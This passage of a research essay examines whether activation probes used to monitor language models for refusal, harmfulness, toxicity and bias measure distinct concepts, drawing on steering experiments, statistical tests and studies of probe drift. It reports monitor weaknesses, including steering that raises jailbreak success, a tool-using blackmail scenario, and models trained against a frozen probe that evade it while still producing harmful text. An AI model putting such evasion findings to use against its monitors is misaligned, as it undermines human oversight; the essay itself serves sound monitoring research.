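where b is the rate of bias in the answers about each group and r is the refusal rate. For Llama, the second factor is 17/40, or 0.43. An instrument that found bias twice as often in its answers about North Koreans would report a ratio of 0.85, which suggests slightly better treatment than Americans received (calculated here).

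If a team trains a bias probe on labels that count refusals as unbiased, the probe may give low scores simply because the model refused. Its scores would then tend to correlate negatively with a refusal probe's. If the team instead labels prompts as biased when they ask the model to rank ethnic groups, the correlation will tend to be positive, because the model will refuse many of those prompts. Neither correlation would show how stereotyped associations relate to refusal.

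### Pairs without a direct comparison

Gender and race are the easiest pair to test next. Cyberey and colleagues built directions for both in the same models, but used the directions to compare methods of measuring each bias. The two directions do not appear to have been compared with each other. The neuron study is only a partial substitute because it covers nationality instead of race and measures shared neurons rather than correlations between scores.

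None of these studies compares probes for stereotypes with probes for hostile statements about the same groups. Stereotypes and hostility can occur separately, since a compliment can rely on a stereotype and an insult can contain none. The link between social bias and judges' errors is also unclear. The cue about the author's identity lowered grades by 2.03 points on BBQ questions but by only 0.55 on a set of mathematics problems, so its effect seems to depend on the subject of the question. However, the unfavourable version of that cue called the author "a known extremist" rather than naming an ethnic or religious group.

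Political slant has the least evidence. Himelstein and colleagues include political groups in their questions, and Llama-3.1-8B chose "liberal" for a student admitted to a prestigious university about 46% of the time (calculated here). That is a stereotype about liberals, which a model could show whether or not its answers favoured liberal policies.

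## What happens to other behaviors when one is steered?

Steering can test discriminant validity even for pairs of concepts that nobody has compared with probes, such as stereotypes and hostility. Researchers steer one concept at a time, measure several behaviors, and record the effects in a steering matrix with a row for each steered concept and a column for each measured behavior. If the concepts are distinct and the directions represent them well, the effects should be large on the diagonal, where the steered concept matches the measured behavior, and the off-diagonal effects, called entanglement, should be small.

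For some pairs of behaviors, steering one changes the other much less. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering along emotion directions changed a model's answers about emotion on 47% of images, but changed its answers about gender much less. Emotion and gender are easy to tell apart, so this is a weak test. *PERSONA* (2026) used a harder pair, nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, but this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

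### SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a much larger matrix from 18 datasets, which they group into nine "perspectives":

| Perspective | What the datasets test |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model complies with plainly harmful requests (SALAD-Bench) |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers (BBQ) |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about groups (ToxiGen) |
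| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that contradict or go beyond a supplied text (three FaithEval sets) |
| Extrinsic hallucination | False claims about facts (PreciseWikiQA) |
| Social behaviors | Favouring a brand, flattering the user, posing as human, prolonging the conversation (four DarkBench sets) |
| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-context questions (ARC-C, GPQA, LongBench v2) |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and changing a user's meaning when rephrasing (DarkBench) |
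| Normative judgment | Moral dilemmas (ETHICS) and political opinions (TwinViews) |

The study compared five methods of steering Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce each of the first five behaviors in turn. Three methods use the difference between class means, and two use the main axis of variation in activations or in the differences between them. Some methods add the direction and others remove it.

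With y for the original score on a dataset and y′ for the score after steering, both between 0 and 1, the two measures are

Effectiveness = (1/n) Σ (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the n datasets for the steered behavior

Entanglement = √[(1/m) Σ (y′ − y)²], over the m other datasets

Suppose steering raises accuracy on BBQ from 0.80 to 0.85 (the numbers are illustrative). Steering has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If scores on three other datasets change by +0.02, −0.10 and 0, entanglement is 0.059. Improvements raise entanglement as much as losses of the same size, and one large change raises it more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

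### The published matrix

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined over the models and methods. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as better.

| Steered | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviors | Reasoning | Epistemic integrity | Normative judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 3.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Hallucination | 0.8 | – | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
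| Bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Reducing refusal had the largest side effects, and nearly all of its effect on social behaviors was harmful. Epistemic integrity was an exception, because it improved more than it worsened. The figure of 12.9 probably understates the side effects of successfully reducing refusal, since three of the five methods barely changed it. Across the whole matrix, harmful changes made up 84% of the squared side effects.

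Individual effects were much larger at the extremes. Social behaviors worsened by up to 76%, and reducing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Reducing hallucination shifted Llama's political views by up to 25% to the right and Gemma's by up to 28% to the left. These are maxima from about a thousand results, so they overstate the typical effect, but the opposite political shifts are hard to reconcile with a fixed link between hallucination and ideology.

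The political result also has a measurement problem. In the standard runs, Llama gave no valid answer to two-thirds of the political questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. The measured shift therefore partly reflects answers that Llama would not have given.

Steering's effect on the target behavior, shown on the diagonal of the matrix, matters as much as its effects on other behaviors. The two best methods closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score for refusal in most models, but no method closed even 20% of it for bias. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, that is a gain of less than 3 points, which is no larger than the side effects of bias steering on social behaviors or normative judgment. The bias row is therefore weak evidence about whether bias is a distinct construct, because the interventions hardly changed bias itself.

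Weak interventions also make the rows harder to compare. Reducing refusal changed bias by 2.8 points, while reducing bias changed refusal by only 0.7, but the refusal interventions were far stronger. Bias steering may have had the larger side effect relative to the change in its own target, so these figures don't establish that refusal influences bias and not the reverse.

### Refusal, toxicity and two kinds of bias

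Reducing refusal made Llama agree with far more toxic statements about groups but hardly changed Qwen's answers. Moral judgments followed the same pattern, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that removing Llama's refusal direction made its moral judgments less accurate. Refusal and toxicity are therefore separable in at least Qwen, since if they were one construct, reducing refusal should have made both models more toxic. However, ToxiGen as used here measures whether a model endorses hostile statements, and a model could reject all of them and still write insults on request.

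In one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, improving implicit bias sometimes worsened explicit bias, which is evidence against treating stereotyping and hostility as a single construct. The effect appeared only with conditional steering, which intervenes when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a chosen vector. Another possible explanation is that the steering direction made the model more noncommittal. This could improve its implicit bias score, because BBQ often rewards "unknown" answers, and also make it less ready to reject a toxic statement.

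In another experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgments, and two of the methods increased both implicit and explicit bias. Whether the two biases look like one construct or two can therefore depend on the intervention.

### Four explanations for a side effect

Suppose steering concept A also changes behavior B. A and B may be the same construct, or A may be one cause of B. The direction for A may be impure, meaning that it also contains something else that affects B. Or steering may have damaged the model in general. The table gives an illustrative pattern for each explanation, in percentage points.

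| Explanation | Steering A changes A, B by | Steering B changes A, B by | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared construct | 30, 28 | 27, 30 | Steer each direction in reverse |
| A is one cause of B | 30, 15 | 1, 30 | Steer A in reverse, using directions from other data |
| Impure direction for A | 30, 15 | 1, 30 | Steer along unrelated concepts built the same way |
| General damage | 30, −15 | −15, 30 | Use random directions and limit the overall change |

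The second and third rows are identical, so a steering matrix alone can't distinguish a causal link from an impure direction. Harmfulness and refusal probably have a causal link, since steering towards harmfulness produced refusals, but steering towards refusal did not make requests seem more harmful. A team can test this by building the direction for A from a different dataset or with a different method. The effect on the other behavior should remain if the link is causal, but may disappear or reverse if it came from an impure direction.

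Siu and colleagues found that one method for reducing Llama's extrinsic hallucination also improved intrinsic hallucination, while another worsened it. A fixed causal link between the two kinds of hallucination would not predict this, so at least one of the steering directions probably contained something besides extrinsic hallucination. They hypothesize that directions overlap because models pack many concepts into fewer dimensions.

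Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models along vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy. In five of the models, the more a vector pointed away from the refusal direction, the more often the steered model complied with harmful requests. The correlations between alignment with the refusal direction and compliance were between −0.92 and −0.95 in these models, but the smallest model showed no such relation (0.15).

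If the overlap causes the side effect, removing it from the vector should remove the side effect. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that this works poorly with the standard refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 24.5% to 35.0%, and removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered it only to 33.6%. Removing a component learned by optimization instead lowered it to 15.7% and largely preserved the intended effect.

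The side effect can therefore be separated from the intended effect, which suggests that the steering direction is impure rather than that the two behaviors share a construct. But the rate with the corrected vector, 15.7%, is well below the unsteered rate. The optimizer did more than remove the side effect; it also made the model safer than it was without steering, which the training objective rewards.

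Removing the overlap between directions can also weaken the intended effect. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making the directions for personality traits orthogonal reduced their dependence on one another but made steering much less effective. The paper suggests that the altered directions push activations outside the range the model normally uses. Alternatively, the traits may share a real component, so removing the overlap removes part of each trait.

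Some overlap may come from the concepts themselves. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) studies sycophancy and rational updating, which both involve changing an answer after a user objects but differ in whether the user offers a good reason. A direction that makes the model less likely to change its answer, whatever the reason, would suppress both.

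### Random directions and steering in reverse

Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much of an effect comes merely from disturbing the activations. Sometimes random directions have almost no effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised a combined quality score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports little or no effect in five of six models when both directions that define the steering were random.

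But random directions are not always neutral. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a model's score for "social" story events by 6.6 points at one strength. Compared with that random direction, positive steering raised the score by 23.7 points and reverse steering lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the effects are about +17 and −24 (calculated here), so without the random control, the direction would appear to work better in reverse. The paper acknowledges that one random direction is a limited control, whereas Martorell and Bianchi used 20.

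Steering in reverse helps distinguish a specific side effect from general damage to the model, because damage tends to lower performance whether the direction is added or subtracted. If adding a direction worsens moral judgments and subtracting it improves them, damage alone can't explain both changes. SteeringSafety lacks this control where it found the largest side effects. Siu and colleagues did not steer towards more refusal, because earlier work had shown that models then refuse everything, and because the models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

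A stricter version of the random control shuffles the labels and builds a direction from the same texts, so that direction follows the natural variation in the activations. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested directions for what a user wants from a reply. The best shuffled directions scored 10 and 9 on its measure of steering, against 14 and 16 for the real ones. These margins are much narrower than most comparisons with random vectors suggest. In an earlier run, one shuffled direction tied with the real one.

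### Cats, weather and other unrelated concepts

Directions for unrelated concepts are an even harder test, because the model represents those concepts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model that rates hazards. A fear direction raised recall for the "red" category by 0.49, while a happiness direction of equal strength raised it by only 0.03, so the effect was not common to all emotions. But at twice that strength, steering away from happiness, or either toward or away from sadness, made most outputs run to the length limit, and the paper excluded those results.

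Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, steered Gemma-3-27B along emotion directions in a scenario where the model could use its tools for blackmail. The effects looked less specific to emotion next to the effects of steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. If steering along a cat direction also changes the rate of blackmail, a change under emotion steering doesn't show that the emotion was responsible. The two directions may share a component, or steering strongly enough along any meaningful direction may disrupt the model's usual choice.

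Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show how a direction can come to mix behavior with topic. Probes read activations at the end of an unsafe passage placed at the start of the model's reply. The probes identified the prompt's topic with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 points above always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, probes trained on one topic gave no improvement on another. If a direction trained to predict behavior also encodes the topic, steering along it may change every behavior that depends on the topic.

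### Limits on the overall change

Strong steering can damage a model so badly that every column of the matrix moves. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that high strengths consistently made models repeat themselves when writing summaries. To avoid such settings, Siu and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

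KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities of each token under the two versions of the model. They rejected any setting with an average above 0.1. For example, if only two tokens are possible and steering lowers the likelier one from 90% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.12, just over the limit. Without the limit, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

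Steering changed reasoning accuracy only slightly, which is further evidence against general damage, although not every reasoning test could have detected such damage. Before steering, Llama answered 26% of the long-context questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

Conditional steering also reduced entanglement compared with unlimited steering, but it makes the matrix a worse test of the constructs. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, use the same idea with two detectors:

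h′ = h + a_H g_H d_H + a_S g_S d_S

Here h is the activation, d_H and d_S are the directions against hallucination and sycophancy, a_H and a_S set their strengths, and each detector's output g lies between 0 and 1. If the hallucination detector's output g_H is zero whenever a prompt tests sycophancy, steering against hallucination cannot change the sycophancy score, even if d_H and d_S are identical. That is useful in a medical assistant, but the small off-diagonal effect would be evidence about the detectors, not the directions. To test the directions, a team should therefore measure the matrix without the detectors.

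## How should a set of monitoring probes be tested?

A team that reports separate scores for refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and bias needs evidence that each score tracks its own concept when the other three change. Steering supplies part of that evidence, and the rest has to come from texts that show some of these concepts but not others. The team should set its passing thresholds in writing before it sees any scores.

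### State what each score excludes

The claim "This score measures harmfulness" must be more specific before any result could disprove it. A testable version is "This score rises when a request would help someone cause injury, and it changes by less than a fifth as much when the model refuses, the user swears or the topic is weapons." The limit of a fifth is illustrative. A team that only sorts conversations for review could accept a higher limit than a team that publishes monthly counts.

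*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes a contract for activation monitors that specifies eight items: the target, a rival monitor that reads only text, the information visible to that rival, what counts as a separate case, when the activation monitor reads the score, the unit to which an alarm applies, the calibration data and the cost. The contract does not include a list of excluded concepts, so the team should add one.

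False-alarm rates per message and per conversation are easy to confuse. If a probe gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, it gives at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations.

### Collect prompts on which the concepts come apart

Testing probes for harmfulness and refusal requires four groups of prompts: harmful requests the model refuses, harmful requests it answers, harmless requests it refuses and harmless requests it answers. The second and third groups are rare in ordinary traffic, but jailbreaks can supply harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless questions that sound alarming can supply ones that it refuses. The refusal labels should come from the monitored model's own replies, because another model may refuse different prompts.

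Jailbreaks add a confound because their format differs from that of plain requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by taking 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and disguising both sets with look-alike characters. It also puts undisguised requests into the same attack template, to separate the effect of the template from that of the characters. On two of the four models tested, the template had the larger effect.

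Their results also show why a test set needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and 99% of the disguised harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% and 30%, respectively. With only the harmful requests, Llama would have looked slightly safer than Qwen.

Tests of bias probes should include texts that don't explicitly mention a group. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of about 1.0 when every text contained a demographic marker, but only 0.55 to 0.75 in more realistic conditions where many texts had none.

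### A worked example with four cells

Suppose a harmfulness probe gives these average scores (all the numbers are illustrative):

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmless request | 1.1 | 0 |

To find the effect of harm, compare harmful with harmless requests separately for refused and answered ones, then average the two differences:

effect of harm = [(2.0 − 1.1) + (1.6 − 0)] / 2 = 1.25

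For the effect of refusal, hold harm fixed instead:

effect of refusal = [(2.0 − 1.6) + (1.1 − 0)] / 2 = 0.75

The probe therefore responds to refusal 60% as strongly as to harm, three times the 20% limit. Most of the response to refusal is among harmless requests, where a refusal adds 1.1 to the score, compared with 0.4 among harmful requests.

A test with only refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones would hide this. The difference between those two cells is 2.0, the sum of the two effects, and the tester would attribute all of it to harm. If scores within each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.92. A probe that ignored refusal and averaged 2.0 on all harmful requests and 0 on all harmless ones would get the same AUROC.

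The same calculation works for any pair of concepts, such as rude and polite versions of harmful and harmless requests. Where the team can edit one property without changing the other, it should also measure how each edit changes the score, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Klein trained restaurant probes on data in which food and service were uncorrelated. Edits to the food remarks still moved the service score by a median of 0.07 of the class gap when increases and decreases could cancel out, and by 0.25 when Klein ignored the sign.

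### Use two methods and estimate their reliability

Each concept needs at least two measures that share neither training data nor token position. For harmfulness, these could be human ratings of the request and a probe trained on WildGuardMix and read at the instruction's last token. For refusal, they could be a probe read at the decision token and a classifier that is trained on different data and takes only the reply as input.

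Measuring each of the four concepts in two ways gives eight measures and 28 correlations. Four of these are between measures of the same concept, and they should exceed the other 24. The team should calculate the correlations twice, once on a sample of real traffic and once on a set with equal numbers of examples for every combination of the concepts. The correlations in traffic show how much the scores overlap in use. In the balanced set, the concepts themselves are uncorrelated, so a high correlation between probes for two different concepts is evidence that at least one of them responds to something besides its own concept.

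A probe's estimated reliability depends on what testers vary between the sets of prompts they compare. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël put the same task texts inside 36 pairs of wordings, with one wording in each pair suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. Directions built from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they used the same pair of wordings, but directions built from different pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Randomly splitting the tasks without changing the wording would therefore have made the probes appear almost perfectly reliable.

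More prompts of the same kind would not have helped. Noël estimates that the reliability of ranking four Qwen2.5 models by their scores would approach 0.02 with unlimited tasks and 0.54 with unlimited wordings. Safety probes may be less sensitive to wording, but a team can find out only by training each probe on several differently worded sets of prompts.

The reliability of a score on one text can be tested separately. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) splits each person's words into two halves, scores both and correlates the results. That could work for abusive tone, which often runs through a whole message, but not for a request whose harm lies in a single clause, where comparing scores across paraphrases is safer. For behavior that varies between attempts, such as refusal of a borderline prompt, the team can split a set of repeated replies instead. *The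 Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for changes in models' answers when irrelevant context is added, and reports an average correlation of 0.73 between halves on one benchmark. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives an estimated reliability of 0.84 for the full set of attempts (calculated here).

Finally, the team should run one intervention test, chosen in advance, to check whether the probe's direction affects the model's judgment of the concept. For harmfulness, the reply inversion test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* is a good template. The controls should include several random directions and directions for unrelated concepts.

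### How many texts are enough?

With 100 texts in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 1 within cells, each effect has a standard error of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 0.95 for the effect of refusal and about 0.43 to 0.80 for the ratio of that effect to the effect of harm, so the probe clearly exceeds the limit of a fifth.

The smallest cells largely determine the precision. With 1,000 texts in each of the two common cells but only 20 in each of the rare ones, the standard error is 0.16, which is larger than with 100 in every cell. The team should therefore put extra effort into finding harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If many prompts are variants of one another, the team should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families of variants, because paraphrases of the same prompt are not independent.

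A weak result from a small sample does not show that a probe is clean. When a score is unrelated to a label, the sample AUROC varies around 0.5 with a variance that Hai and Li use to plan bias audits:

variance = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. In the four-cell example, the harmfulness probe separates refused from answered requests with an AUROC of 0.78 among harmless texts and 0.61 among harmful ones. With 100 texts per cell, chance alone would usually give between 0.42 and 0.58, so both results show dependence on refusal. With 20 per cell, the range is 0.32 to 0.68, and 0.61 would look like chance. Hai and Li recommend calling such a result "underpowered", not "unbiased".

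Alarm thresholds need their own data. Suppose a team sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The false-alarm rate on new harmless cases exceeds 5% only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. The team therefore needs at least 59 cases for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, 299 for a 1% rate and 2,995 for 0.1% (calculated here from Gao's formula). These are minimums for setting any such threshold, and the probe may still miss most harmful cases.

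In Gao's tests, a monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. In a test with AI agents that use tools, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%, depending on the monitor, on new tasks that the calibration cases did not represent.

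### A test for one measure per construct

A multitrait-multimethod matrix requires comparing two measures of the same concept, but sometimes a team has only one, such as a single set of crowd ratings for toxicity. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test for this situation. It checks whether an algorithm's score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts a specified outcome it should not predict.

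For a harmfulness probe with refusal as the excluded outcome, the test has four steps:

1. On held-out texts, fit one logistic curve that converts the score into a probability of harm and another that converts it into a probability of refusal.
2. On new texts, calculate the prediction error for each label, for example by log-loss.
3. Subtract the error for harm from the error for refusal on each text.
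4. Use a one-sided test of whether these differences are typically above zero. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the ranks of positive and negative differences.

The null hypothesis is that the probe's score predicts refusal at least as well as harm. If the team rejects this hypothesis, it has evidence of discriminant validity with respect to refusal. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the probe may be at fault or the sample may be too small. If the target has several acceptable labels, the test ranks the errors within each case instead.

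The test assumes that the harm label reflects real harmfulness better than the refusal label does. If crowd workers mark a request as harmful whenever they expect a model to refuse it, a probe can pass by reproducing their mistake. The cases must also be independent, and the signed-rank test is a test of the average difference only if the differences are roughly symmetrical.

Testing each of four probes against three excluded concepts takes 12 tests. Coston uses Holm's correction to limit the risk of a false pass. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails.

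Coston applied the test to a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, its predictions had a lower error for race than for any of the other three outcomes, and its AUROC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, and could not establish that it predicted re-arrest better than whether a defendant was under 25. The comparison with race also narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a corrected limit of 0.025.

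Even after calibration, a score's log-loss depends on how common the outcome is. In the law school data, 93% of students were white and about half had above-median grades. A score with no information about either would have a log-loss of 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades (calculated here), so race would appear easier to predict. This may help explain why a version of the model trained to hide race also failed, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race. Conversely, if 2% of a team's test texts are harmful and the model refuses half of all the texts, a useless harmfulness score could pass. Using equal numbers of texts in the four cells (harmful or not, refused or not) prevents this, because both labels are then positive half the time.

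Even then, Coston's test is a modest standard. With a large enough sample, the probe in the four-cell example should pass because it follows harm more closely than it follows refusal, even though refusal affects its score 60% as much as harm does. The test can detect a probe that mainly measures the wrong concept, but the team still needs the four-cell comparison to see how much an excluded concept affects the score.

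### Decide what to report

If the intervals are too wide to decide, the team needs more texts. Otherwise there are four options:

| Finding | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each score agrees with the other measure of its concept, and excluded concepts have effects below the limit | Keep separate scores | Labels, thresholds and repeated tests for every concept |
| A score follows its concept but also an excluded one | Retrain on decorrelated data | Finding or writing the rare combinations, and perhaps a lower headline AUROC |
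| Two scores remain nearly interchangeable on balanced texts after retraining | Merge into one general score | No separate counts, and less help in finding the cause of an alarm |
| A score consistently follows something narrower than its name | Report it under the narrower name | A visible gap that another monitor may have to fill |

The probe in the example belongs in the second row. Retraining it does not necessarily make it much less accurate. AUROC barely fell when Klein removed the nuisance direction before fitting probes.

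Merging the probes is reasonable if every alarm goes to the same reviewer. It also makes the total false-alarm rate easier to limit, since four separate probes that each flag 1% of harmless conversations can together flag up to 4%.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe distinguished attacks from clean sessions almost perfectly, but its AUROC for attacks against scrambled text was 0.489, which is close to chance. That comparison used only 20 cases of each kind, but it gives no evidence that the probe responds to the instruction itself. "Unexpected text on screen" might therefore be a more accurate name for the score than "prompt injection".

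### Do not multiply the miss rates

Keeping several scores can make a team overconfident. Suppose one probe misses 10% of harmful requests and another misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

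joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The measured correlation (ρ) between truth probes on pairs of different models averaged 0.28. At that value, the two probes in the example would both miss the same 2.3% of harmful requests, or about 233 in 10,000 (calculated here). That is nearly five times the number obtained by multiplying their miss rates. At worst, the other probe misses every request that the better probe misses, and the figure is 500 in 10,000. Two probes on the same model's activations could easily have a higher correlation than probes on different models.

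Choosing more varied monitors may help less than choosing more accurate ones. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation for one type of probe fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A team should therefore directly count the harmful requests that both probes miss. To support a claim that at most 0.5% of harmful requests get past both probes, it would need to test about 600 independent harmful requests and find none that both miss (our calculation, at 95% confidence).

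### Does a monitor need to do more than predict?

One objection to all this work is that a monitor only has to predict, so if refusal helps a probe find harmful requests, engineers should welcome the extra signal. The argument is good when the probe is the first stage of a cascade and is tested on the traffic it will receive. The four-cell probe would do well there as long as the model refused nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones.

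But the prediction can fail when the relation between harm and refusal changes, even if the average score in each cell stays the same. In the extreme case, the model answers every harmful request and refuses every harmless one. The difference between the averages then falls from 2.0 to 0.5, and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.64.

Less extreme changes in refusal happen in practice. Llama refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when Zhang and colleagues disguised them. With the illustrative cell averages, the difference between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests would fall from 1.86 to 0.91. Even a team that cares only about prediction needs to know how much its probe depends on refusal, because attackers and later training can change when the model refuses.

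### Repeat the tests after each model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after refusal training, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

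Duan's probe for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, the harmfulness probe in 36% and the "refusal-compliance" probe in 8%. The name "refusal-compliance" is doubtful because that probe was trained to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, not refused from answered ones. It is arguably a second harmfulness probe, in which case one of two probes for the same concept degraded far more often than the other.

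The damage was usually repairable. Duan fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, using unlabelled texts processed by both versions of a model, and this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But Duan judged repair by AUROC, and a probe can regain its AUROC while depending more on an excluded concept. Fine-tuning can also bring two scores closer together, as HARC did, without making either less accurate. The team should therefore repeat the four-cell test after any fine-tuning, with new replies and new refusal labels from the updated model. After quantization, a smaller check is probably enough.

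In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, training models against a frozen probe moved their activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the models still produced mostly harmful text. The activations still encoded harmfulness, so a team that trains a model against its own monitor should compare the old probe with a newly trained one before trusting a fall in the score.
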